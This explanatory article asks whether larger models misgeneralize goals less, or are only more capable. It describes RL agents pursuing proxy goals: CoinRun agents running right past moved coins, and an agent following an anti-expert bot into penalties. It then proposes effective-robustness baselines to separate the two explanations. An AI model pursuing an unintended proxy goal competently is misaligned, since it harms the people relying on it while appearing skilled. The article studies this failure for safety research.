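# Does scale reduce goal misgeneralization, or only raise capability? Accuracy on the line and effective robustness as a baseline

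## What is goal misgeneralization, and why does a falling rate in larger models need a baseline?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a situation unlike its training acts competently, but toward an aim its designers did not intend. This can happen even if the scoring in training was correct, because an unintended aim can earn the same score there as the intended one, and the model may learn it instead. AI safety researchers worry about this failure because a skilled system with the wrong aim can do more damage than one that breaks. They might hope that it becomes less common as models get larger, and a few observations suggest that it does. But larger models also get better at nearly everything, so a lower rate of unintended behaviour might come from better-learned goals or from general competence, and the raw rate cannot separate the two.

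A model learns from training data, which are labelled examples or, in reinforcement learning, the situations an agent meets by trial and error and the rewards it collects in them. Statisticians treat these data as draws from a source, called a distribution. New data from the same source are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). A difference in distribution between the training data and the data the model meets later is a distribution shift. For a classifier trained on photographs of cows in Alpine pastures, a new photograph of a cow in an Alpine pasture is ID, and a photograph of a cow on a sandy beach is OOD. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) note in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such a classifier will typically fail to recognize the cow on the beach.

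### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses a video game called CoinRun, described in OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on as many different ones as the experimenters like. In each level, the agent must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the end. The agent dies if it touches an obstacle and gets a reward only for collecting the coin.

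Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the expanded version of the 2021 paper, trained neural-network agents on 100,000 of these levels. The agent always started on the left, with the coin at the far right against a wall. The agents became good at the game. The researchers then tested them on new levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents mostly ignored it, dodged the obstacles as skilfully as before, and ran on to the right-hand end. The behaviour was consistent across ten training runs, each with a different random starting point.

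The agents could have learned either "run to the right" or "run to the tall wall". To tell these apart, the group made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it, which favours "run to the right".

In CoinRun, the intended goal is to collect the coin. Running right is a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that earns the same score in training. Both goals lead to the same behaviour on ordinary levels, so testing on ordinary levels, even new ones, can't separate them. A test where the two goals lead to different behaviour, such as a level with the coin moved, is called a distinguishing test. Only distinguishing tests can reveal goal misgeneralization.

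Koch and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization is a hard problem because training can fail to distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, and realistic environments are likely to contain many proxies that track the reward in training and stop tracking it later. They concede that it may seem unfair to blame an agent for missing a distinction that its training never drew.

Langosco and colleagues tested how persistent the proxy is by training a series of agents on mixtures where 0 to 20% of the levels had a randomly placed coin. They counted how often an agent died or got stuck in the training environments, and how often it reached the end of the level without getting the coin on levels with random coins. Agents missed the coin much less often when just 2% of the training levels had a random coin, and more randomization helped further. An agent that ignores coins will still sometimes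 run into one by chance, so the group also measured how often agents hit an invisible coin.

In a DeepMind replication with a slightly different setup, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) kept the coin near the end of every training level but let its position vary over the rightmost 20% of the level. Agents trained this way collected coins placed anywhere. The proxy was harder to remove in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues widened the region in which the cheese could appear, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

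These experiments varied the training data but not the size of the network. Developers who build a larger model usually train it on more data too, and that data may well include more situations in which the intended goal and the proxy goal lead to different behavior. The rate of goal misgeneralization could therefore fall from one model generation to the next because of a change in the data, like the 2% of random coins, even if the extra parameters contributed nothing.

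### Wrong goal or missing skill

A model that does badly out of distribution may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have lost the ability to act competently. In the second case, called capability misgeneralization, the model pursues no coherent goal. Conference slides by Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in CoinRun by altering the contrast of the agent's view of the game.

Shah and colleagues provide a cleaner pair of cases by testing one agent under both kinds of shift. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world with obstacles and coloured spheres, which it must visit in an order that changes from episode to episode. It earns a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each wrong sphere, and it can observe its past rewards. During training, a partner bot that knows the right order is sometimes present. The agent learns to follow the bot and to remember the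 order after the bot leaves. Following the bot is not itself rewarded, but it is an excellent way to earn rewards.

For the first shift, the experimenters flipped the agent's view of the world upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. For the second, they replaced the expert bot with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent navigated well, but it followed the anti-expert around the obstacles from one wrong sphere to the next, collecting penalties, and scored far below a policy that moves at random. An agent with the intended goal would have followed at first, noticed the penalty, and started exploring for the right order. Competence made the outcome worse here, since an agent that does nothing usually ends an episode with a reward of 0 or 1.

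People sort these two cases easily by watching the videos. Doing it by rule takes a definition, and the two groups offer different ones.

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, meaning a record of what the policy (the agent's learned way of choosing actions) did in one episode. On one explanation, an "agent" produced it by trying to maximize some reward function R. On the other, a "device" d produced it, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions with no aim behind it. Averaging over all the candidates, weighted by a prior η, gives

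p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward on the test and its trajectories τ are, on average, more probable under a model of agents, p_agt(τ), than under a model of devices, p_dev(τ). The researchers tested this definition on a small grid with artificial trajectories. They found a 0.9999 probability that paths heading efficiently for the wrong square came from an agent, and a probability of about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they stumbled on a memorized route. They acknowledge that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down.

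Shah and colleagues give a definition that is less mathematical but stricter about ability. It requires that, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal, its behaviour does not achieve that goal, and its behaviour fits some other goal, meaning that the model performs well at that other task without further tuning. A model is "capable" of a task in a setting if tuning it to do the task well there would be quick compared with teaching it the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewriting the prompt or doing a little extra training on a small amount of data. Shah and colleagues call this definition of capability provisional, and they say that a "goal" in their sense need not correspond to anything the model represents internally or wants.

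The ability clause can change whether an agent counts as a case of goal misgeneralization. A CoinRun agent might see so poorly that it cannot pick out a coin unless the coin is next to a wall. It would then run skillfully to the right, past every moved coin. Under the first definition it counts, because it acts purposefully and scores low. Under the second it may not, because it cannot do the intended task in that setting and a little tuning might not help. This difference matters more for comparing small and large models than for judging a single agent, because ability changes with size.

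### Why less misbehaviour is ambiguous

Shah and colleagues remark that larger models, larger datasets and more computation often improve robustness in general, which is one reason to expect scale to reduce goal misgeneralization. Koch and colleagues suggest another: when the true reward is hard to predict, a model with more capacity may be less likely to fall back on a proxy, because it can model the true reward better. Neither group tested whether scale helps. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show the failure, so we can learn little from them about how common it is. They asked for systematic work on several questions, including how goal misgeneralization changes with scale.

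A year later, a partial answer appeared in the appendix of *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023). They took a model that had learned to play Minecraft from 70,000 hours of gameplay video and tuned it to follow short instructions, given as text or as a video clip. Overgeneralizing is among its most common mistakes. After a clip of someone punching a cow, for example, the agent may run up to the nearest animal of any kind and punch that. *STEVE-1* connects this with goal misgeneralization and states that the agent's tendency to misgeneralize "decreases with scale", but supports this with a single example. When told to look up and punch a tree to get a wooden log, a version trained on less data often looked into the air and punched nothing, while a version trained on more data walked over to a nearby tree first and then looked up.

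The paper compares different amounts of data and gives no numbers for the comparison. Its separate scaling experiments also increase the data while keeping the model at 248 million parameters. Lifshitz and colleagues are cautious about the pattern and call for closer measurement of the relationship. If the pattern is real, what would it mean?

The agent with less data may have learned a proxy goal, something like "make the motions in the clip", which more data then corrected. Or it may simply not yet have been able to find a tree and harvest it. The same paper offers some support for this second reading. In the scaling experiments, log collection stayed roughly level until the agent had trained on about 60 million frames of gameplay, then improved rapidly. Another version, which Lifshitz and colleagues trained without the 70,000 hours of video behind the main agent, could not find and chop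 down trees at all. An agent of this type can therefore lack the skill to gather logs, and without that skill it may well end up punching the air whatever its goal. By the standard of Shah and colleagues, the air-punching would count as goal misgeneralization only if someone showed that the weaker agent could quickly learn to fetch the log, and *STEVE-1* does not test this.

A larger model's failure rate can fall just because the model is more capable. Suppose a small agent can reach a moved coin on 40 levels out of 100, and it goes for the coin on half of those and runs past it on the other half. It collects 20 coins. A larger agent can reach the coin on 80 levels and also goes for it on half of them, so it collects 40. The success rate has doubled and the failure rate has dropped from 80% to 60%, which could be mistaken for evidence that scale improves alignment. But the two agents chose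 the coin equally often on levels where they could reach both goals.

Measuring competence on ordinary levels helps, up to a point. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) carefully checks competence in its cheese-finding tasks. It scores agents on levels where the intended and proxy goals agree, and also scores them by the proxy goal on levels where the two disagree. In two of the tasks, all the agents did well on the first kind of level. On the second kind, the results suggested that agents with a low true score still had enough skill to pursue the proxy. This rules out general incompetence, but it does not show that an agent could have reached cheese in an unfamiliar place if it had tried. The small agent in the invented case lacks this narrower skill on 60 levels out of 100.

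The comparison needs a capability baseline, which is the result on a goal test that a model's competence alone would predict. Research on image classifiers already uses such a baseline. A classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar photographs follows its accuracy on familiar ones closely enough for a straight line to predict it, and only accuracy above that prediction counts as robustness. The same method applied to goals counts only intended-goal behaviour beyond the model's capability baseline, a surplus that one might call excess goal robustness.

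Two hypotheses could explain a falling rate of goal misgeneralization in larger models. On the capability hypothesis, larger models show the intended behaviour more often only to the extent that they are more competent. On a plot of intended behaviour on distinguishing tests against competence, models of every size should then fall along one curve, with the larger ones further up it. On the goal hypothesis, scale also changes which goal a model learns. Larger models should then sit above the curve for smaller models, because they pursue the intended goal more often than their competence predicts. Both hypotheses could be partly true, in which case the size of the gap above the curve would measure how much of the improvement comes from the change in learned goals. If only capability has grown, a large model that still fails a distinguishing test holds its proxy goal as firmly as a small one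 would, and has more skill to pursue it with.

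## How closely does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on unfamiliar data?

For image classifiers, accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data very closely. Researchers discovered this while checking whether scores were inflated on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand), two collections of labelled photographs that have long been the field's standard tests. Everyone compares models on the same held-out images, so a decade of tuning might have fitted the models to those particular images.

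Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the original images came from. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images from the photo site Flickr, uploaded in a similar period to the originals. They ran both the old and new images through classifiers from about ten years of research.

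Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet loss amounts to roughly five years of progress. Yet the ranking of the models barely moved. AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and was 64th both times. Two simple formulas describe the results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%
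ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

For a network with 78.3% on the original ImageNet images, the formula predicts 66.7% on the new ones, and the measured figure was 67.0%.

The slopes are evidence against the worry that tuning inflated the scores. If it had, the newest models should lose the most accuracy, because they followed the most rounds of tuning. With a slope above 1, they lose the least. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still explain a similar drop for every model, but they think it more likely that the new images are slightly harder. To investigate, they built three versions of the new ImageNet test from correctly labelled Flickr images. The versions differed in how often crowd workers had selected each image as a match for its class. On the version with the most often selected images, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original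 test. On the version that best matched the original's selection rates, it was 11.8 points lower. A straight line fitted the results for all three versions.

### Three thousand models

A rebuilt test set is a mild shift, and the line might have been specific to it. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the line much more widely. They trained many models independently on data from one distribution, varying the architecture, the amount of data, the random seed and the training algorithm. They then plotted each model's accuracy on a held-out ID test set on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on an OOD test set on the vertical axis. The study included more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test-set evaluations, with models ranging from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to modern neural networks.

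They also stretched both axes, because a straight line between two raw accuracies can't hold at every accuracy. The CIFAR-10 formula above gives a model that guesses at random among ten classes (10% correct) an accuracy of −56% on the new images. The probit transformation avoids this by mapping the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. The probit of an accuracy p is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal (bell) curve. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 90% is 1.28 and that of 99% is 2.33. The logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), has nearly the same effect, and its values for these accuracies are 0, 2.20 and 4.60. On either scale, a one-point gain is a larger step near 100% than near 50%. Going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is about eleven times as large a step in probits as going from 50% to 51%. Miller and colleagues found that the trends became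 substantially more precise on stretched axes.

Recht and colleagues had already seen a better fit with probits and offered a toy model of how it could come about. Suppose each image has a difficulty, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each classifier has a single number s, its skill, and it gets an image right with probability Φ(s − difficulty). Averaging over the images gives

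accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ),

so the probit of the accuracy is (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is linear in s. Now take two test sets with means μ₁, μ₂ and variances σ₁², σ₂². Eliminating s gives

probit(accuracy₂) = u · probit(accuracy₁) + v, with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data follows from the assumption that classifiers differ only in skill, which a single number can describe. Recht and colleagues warn against taking this as the true explanation, but the assumption matters because we would have no reason to expect a model that differed in some other way to fall on the line.

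Miller and colleagues use R² to measure how well a straight line fits. R² is the share of the variation in probit-scaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. If R² were 1, every model would lie exactly on the line.

| Trained on | Tested OOD on | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same ten labels, images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
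| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered household objects | The same with altered lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | Photographs from new camera traps | 0.881 | 66 |
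| Wildlife photographs, from scratch | Photographs from new camera traps | 0.536 | 63 |

The correlation is much weaker in the wildlife rows than in the others, and pretrained models there follow a different line from models trained from scratch. For a few other shifts, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, Miller and colleagues found no precise line.

In cases where the line holds, Miller and colleagues tested what moves a model along it. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, they varied the hyperparameters (settings that the developer picks, here including model size), the length of training, and the amount of training data, from 1% to 80% of the full set. Each change affected the models' accuracy but kept them on the same line, with an R² of 0.99. The result held for four other shifts, including the satellite images.

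In these experiments, a larger network was better on unfamiliar data by about as much as its accuracy on familiar data implied. The capability hypothesis predicts the same pattern for goals. But the extra data always came from the same distribution as the rest, so the experiments did not test larger models trained on a broader mix of data.

### Why theory did not predict it

The older theory of domain adaptation (learning on one distribution for use on another) permits a much messier picture. Its guarantees have the form

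|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where f is a model, D and D′ are the ID and OOD distributions, and d is a distance between them. Say the distance is 0.3 and two models both have an ID accuracy of 90%. The bound then lets one of them score 60% out of distribution and the other 100%. It makes OOD accuracy predictable only if d is small, and then the two accuracies must be nearly equal. Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracy that was highly predictable and also far below ID accuracy.

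The line is consistent with the bounds, since the points lie inside them. The bounds cover any model, while the line is a regularity among the models that people actually train, on some shifts. The theory therefore allows models that fall off the line and shifts that have no line. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) gives a recent example of a shift without a line. It covers shifts in how labels are distributed across data sources, and found that ID accuracy on the worst-off group of examples did not strongly correlate with the same measure out of distribution. This is thin evidence, because the comparison used only five training runs, which differed in their random seeds.

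According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), experiments with LAIONet and ImageNot, two more recent alternatives to the ImageNet image dataset, again show that accuracy drops sharply while the ranking of models stays stable. A stable ranking is a weaker finding than a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, because it doesn't show how far apart the models are.

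### Language models, 2020 to 2022

The first evidence from language came from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), in which a model answers questions by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) used the original method to build four new test sets, one from Wikipedia and the others from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on these sets. They scored the models by F1, which measures the overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

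Models did about as well on the new Wikipedia passages as before, but their scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on *New York Times* text, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. A straight line relating models' original scores to their new ones fitted each of the four sets, with R² values of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.89 in the same order, so the fit weakened as the text became less like Wikipedia. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions per set, and their scores dropped by at most 3 points.

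Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, extended this to over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. SQuAD was the ID test, and fifteen other datasets, from exam questions to medical articles, were the OOD tests. On logit-scaled axes, models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD (trained further on the task) followed one trend whatever their architecture. Within the BERT and GPT-2 families, the group found no strong relation between a model's number of parameters and its distance from the trend. Models trained with two methods designed to improve robustness also stayed on the trend. Models that answered with no fine-tuning, or with a few examples in the prompt, were above it.

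The pattern was less consistent in text classification. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 21 language models on eight tasks with fifteen OOD datasets. OOD scores were on average about 20% lower than ID scores, in relative terms. The two scores correlated linearly on most tasks but inversely on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task. Yang and colleagues suspect that the inverse correlation may be due to a small test sample.

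In GLUE-X, T5-small and DistilBERT had nearly the same average ID score, 80.35 and 80.21, but their average OOD scores were 65.43 and 61.94. That gap of about 3.5 points shows a much looser relationship between ID and OOD scores than the CIFAR-10 models had. Yang and colleagues also concluded that architecture influenced OOD robustness more than the number of parameters did, whereas Awadalla and colleagues saw no effect of architecture. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because the two groups used different tasks and different measures of robustness. GLUE-X ranks robustness by the percentage lost and does not fit a trend line.

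### Does the pattern hold for current language models?

All of these results come from an earlier period. In 2022 a researcher could fine-tune a model on SQuAD and treat SQuAD as the familiar data. People now mostly use models without fine-tuning them, and often only the developer knows what a model was trained on. Yang and colleagues already noted that out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is hard to define for a model whose training text is undisclosed. Recent tests work around this problem in different ways, and none repeats the original experiment.

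One way to test this is to reword a well-known benchmark. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, and gave them to 34 models. Scores fell significantly, while the ranking of the models stayed relatively stable. This is the same broad pattern as in 2019, but here the models' scores were so spread out that rewording was unlikely to change the ranking much. Average scores on the original questions range from 87% down to 24%, and six models score 24%, which is about what guessing would get on four-option questions.

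*YourBench* (2025) tested eight models on entirely new questions in seven subjects from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The models' average scores across the seven subjects correlated very strongly with their averages on the original questions (r = 0.96), and their ranking stayed the same. Across the 56 model-subject pairs, the correlation was only 0.38, so a model's score in one subject predicted its score on new questions in that subject fairly weakly. Tests of a model's goals are usually narrow, so they are more like a single subject than the average.

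The largest recent study, by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, covers over 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during or after training). It replaces accuracy with loss, which measures how improbable the model found the correct text, so lower is better. The familiar side is the loss on held-out general text, L_val, and the unfamiliar side is the loss on the correct answers of benchmark tasks, L_test. The two follow a shifted power law:

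L_test ≈ K · (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test.

Here E_val and E_test are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given text could reach, and K and κ are fitted numbers. Subtracting the lowest losses and taking logarithms turns this relationship into a straight line with slope κ, much as the probit transform does for accuracies.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one factor at a time. Model size, context length (how much text the model handles at once) and optimizer settings had a negligible effect on the curve. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, changed it only slightly. Changing the pretraining text shifted it a lot. A Mamba model with 421 million parameters, trained on FineWeb-Edu, had an average loss of 3.63 on general text and 3.88 on the benchmarks. Training on a different collection, a version of The Pile, lowered the loss on general text to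 3.41 but raised the loss on the benchmarks to 4.70.

This is the best evidence that the pattern holds for language models, and it also shows that the pattern depends on the training text. A baseline fitted to one developer's models may therefore not suit another's, or even the same developer's next generation, if the training text differs.

This evidence has limits. The models that the group trained itself had only around 420 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. The group expects larger models to behave the same way but did not measure this. Loss is also different from accuracy. One Mamba model never beat chance on a science-question benchmark, although its loss there followed the curve. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence about loss. In its experiments, ID loss predicted OOD performance better than measures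 of the geometry of a model's internal representations did.

### What is left after the prediction

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested whether a model that does better on one OOD dataset than its ID accuracy predicts also does better than predicted on others. They used two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, and had them judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural language inference. They fine-tuned each model on a small sample from one dataset and, at checkpoints along the way, tested it on that dataset and seven others. For each OOD dataset they fitted a curve that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, then correlated the gaps between actual and predicted accuracy across pairs of datasets. They found no consistent trend. Two datasets could have a positive correlation in one model and a negative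 one in another, and the correlations did not get stronger with model size. Beating the prediction on one test was therefore poor evidence that a model would beat it on another, at least for this task and for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

For OPT models trained on the inference dataset SNLI, accuracy on that dataset did not predict accuracy on another dataset, PAWS. The models, in four sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, scored 94% to 96% on SNLI but about 50% on PAWS, which is chance level.

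HANS, another of the seven, is closer to the distinguishing tests that matter for goals, because it was built to expose models that rely on superficial cues. OPT models trained on a different inference dataset, MNLI, improved steadily on HANS across four sizes, from 51.7% to 59.3%. It's unclear from these results whether larger models rely less on the cues or are just more accurate in general, because ID accuracy also rose with size, from 81.6% to 89.0%, and HANS scores varied by as much as eight points between runs of the same model.

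## What is effective robustness, and how is it calculated?

Effective robustness is how much better a model does on unfamiliar data than we would expect from its accuracy on familiar data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use two hypothetical classifiers to explain why this measure is needed. Model A gets 80% of familiar images right and 75% of unfamiliar ones, while Model B gets 90% and 76%. Model B is more accurate on both, but its accuracy drops by 14 points rather than 5, so it is unclear which model is more robust.

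B's OOD accuracy is only one point higher than A's, down from a ten-point lead on familiar images. B lost 14 points under the shift and A lost 5, so Taori and colleagues would call A the more robust model. ID accuracy is a confounder here because it raises a model's OOD score whether or not the model copes well with the shift. Ranking models by OOD score therefore partly ranks them by their ability at the ordinary task. Comparing the two coin-collecting agents described earlier has the same problem, because the stronger one collected twice as many coins without choosing the coin any more often.

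Taori and colleagues found that this mistake was common. Researchers typically claimed that a technique improved robustness because accuracy on a shifted test set had risen, but in many cases accuracy on the standard test had risen too.

### Baseline, effective robustness and relative robustness

The baseline function β(x) is the OOD accuracy expected of an ordinary model whose ID accuracy is x. The effective robustness of a model f is whatever it achieves beyond that:

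ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

An ordinary model lies on the trend line and has a ρ of about zero. A model above the line has a positive ρ, and a model below it has a negative one.

A positive ρ does not mean that a technique is worth using. A technique could make a model worse on familiar images and slightly worse on unfamiliar ones, and the model would then have a positive ρ because the baseline for its new, lower ID accuracy has dropped even further. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares the treated model f′ with the same model f before treatment:

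τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f).

A useful technique needs both τ and ρ to be positive. If only τ is positive, the technique has made the model more accurate, but any other way of gaining the same ID accuracy would probably have raised OOD accuracy as much. If only ρ is positive, the untreated model does at least as well on the shifted data.

The two quantities are connected. Since a model's OOD accuracy is its baseline plus its ρ, we can split τ into two parts:

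τ(f′) = [β(acc_ID(f′)) − β(acc_ID(f))] + [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)].

The first bracket is the change in OOD accuracy that comes with the change in ID accuracy, and the second is the change in effective robustness. If we treat an increase in model size as the "technique", τ is the larger model's total OOD gain, and the second bracket is the part of that gain that its general ability does not explain.

### A case where the two measures disagree

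Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 that used a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on far more data than usual. Most of the test conditions alter existing images, for example with noise, blur or fog, but seven use unmodified images.

Four of these seven use frames from videos, and two of those four test whether a classifier stays correct when the frame changes slightly. These two use sets of neighbouring frames that people checked to make sure they look nearly the same. The ID score is the classifier's accuracy on one "anchor" frame from each set. For the shifted score, a set counts as correct only if the classifier gets the anchor and all of the similar frames around it (up to 20) right.

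Adversarially trained models, which learn from images with tiny pixel changes chosen to fool them, had positive effective robustness on two video datasets. Their average ρ was +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But their average τ was negative on both, at −8.5 and −0.7 points respectively.

Those averages cover different sets of models, since Taori and colleagues computed τ only for variants of the ResNet50 network, where an untreated version was available for comparison. For these variants, the average ρ was +4.3 and +3.9. If the untreated ResNet50 lies on the trend line, then the treatment's reduction in ID accuracy lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust by about 12.8 points, and its effective robustness made up 4.3 of them. The untreated network would have been the better choice for classifying shaky video.

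Other ResNet50 variants had positive ρ and τ. One, trained on JPEG-compressed images, had a ρ of +5.4 and a τ of +6.3 on the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust, measured against ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The same model's ρ was −0.2 on ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set, so effective robustness depends on the shift as well as the model.

### Fitting the line

Calculating ρ takes seven steps.

1. Choose the ordinary models. Taori and colleagues used only the standard ones, whose developers had no robustness technique in mind and used no data beyond the usual ImageNet training set.
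2. Make the two test sets comparable. ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects, shares 113 classes with ImageNet, so the matching ID accuracy covers only those 113 classes.
3. Take the logit of every ID accuracy and every OOD accuracy.
4. Fit a straight line through the ordinary models by least squares: logit(y) = w · logit(x) + b.
5. Convert back to accuracies. The inverse of the logit is expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b).
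6. Subtract β(x) from the actual OOD accuracy of the model under study.
7. Estimate the uncertainty of the line by bootstrapping: draw a new set of ordinary models at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and refit. Taori and colleagues did this 1,000 times and drew a band that contains 95% of the fitted lines.

The second step is easy to overlook. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) averages effective robustness across ImageNet variants with different class lists, such as one with 200 classes and one with 1,000. The average is negative for every model, which the paper attributes to the mismatch in classes.

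The bootstrap in the last step covers only the uncertainty in the line's position. Each model's accuracy is also uncertain because the test set is a finite sample of images, and Taori and colleagues plot a separate interval for that.

For a worked example, suppose that the fitted line is

logit(y) = 0.9 · logit(x) − 0.5.

The slopes and intercepts in this paragraph are invented but realistic. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fitted a slope of 0.92 and an intercept of −0.49 for the shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, and a slope of 0.83 and an intercept of −0.47 for the shift from CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt version of it.

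| Model | ID accuracy | logit(x) | 0.9 · logit(x) − 0.5 | β(x) | Actual OOD accuracy | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 80% | 1.386 | 0.748 | 67.9% | 67.9% | 0 |
| Large, ordinary | 90% | 2.197 | 1.478 | 81.4% | 81.4% | 0 |
| Large, above the line | 90% | 2.197 | 1.478 | 81.4% | 85.0% | +3.6 |
| Model A | 80% | 1.386 | 0.748 | 67.9% | 75.0% | +7.1 |
| Model B | 90% | 2.197 | 1.478 | 81.4% | 76.0% | −5.4 |

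The large ordinary model has an error rate of 19% out of distribution, compared with 32% for the small one. Its effective robustness is still zero, because any ordinary model with an ID accuracy of 90% would have about the same error rate. The large model above the line scores 17.1 points higher out of distribution than the small one. About 13.5 of those points are expected from its higher ID accuracy, and the other 3.6 are effective robustness.

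If these five were agents on a distinguishing test, with competence on the horizontal axis and intended behaviour on the vertical axis, the first two rows would fit the capability hypothesis, and the third would partly support the goal hypothesis.

### Why not use something simpler?

Taori and colleagues introduce the idea using the drop from ID to OOD accuracy, which is easier to compute than ρ because it doesn't require a line or other models. On the invented line, an ordinary model with 80% ID accuracy drops 12.1 points, while a larger one with 90% drops 8.6 points. The smaller drop would make the larger model look more robust, although both are ordinary.

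The ratio of OOD accuracy to ID accuracy has the same problem. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) defines effective robustness as this ratio, and warns that this differs from the usual definition. Ponnock trained small image classifiers to copy another model's attention patterns, meaning which parts of an image the model uses when it processes a given part. Across fifteen training runs, the ratio correlated almost perfectly with how late training stopped (r = 0.978). When Ponnock recomputed the results with a fitted baseline, the correlation turned negative.

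This can happen on the invented line, where an ordinary model has a ratio of 0.85 at 80% ID accuracy and 0.90 at 90%. Anything that raises ID accuracy, such as longer training, can therefore raise the ratio without moving the model off the line. The two definitions rank models in the same order if the models have equal ID accuracy. Ponnock's main comparisons use models matched in this way, but models of very different sizes rarely have equal ID accuracy.

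A baseline can predict quantities other than accuracy. *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (2026) uses a classifier's ordinary accuracy to predict how well it tolerates changes in image scale, then examines the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted tolerance. They ranged from −0.055 for one small network to +0.057 for another architecture. A baseline for goals would also have to predict something other than accuracy, namely how often a model does what its designers intended.

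### What the number depends on

Deciding which models count as ordinary involves judgement. Taori and colleagues class image classifiers trained with AutoAugment, an automatically chosen recipe for distorting training images, as standard models, but they class those trained with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, as having a robustness technique. Both methods alter the training images, so someone else could reasonably have classed the models differently and obtained a slightly different line.

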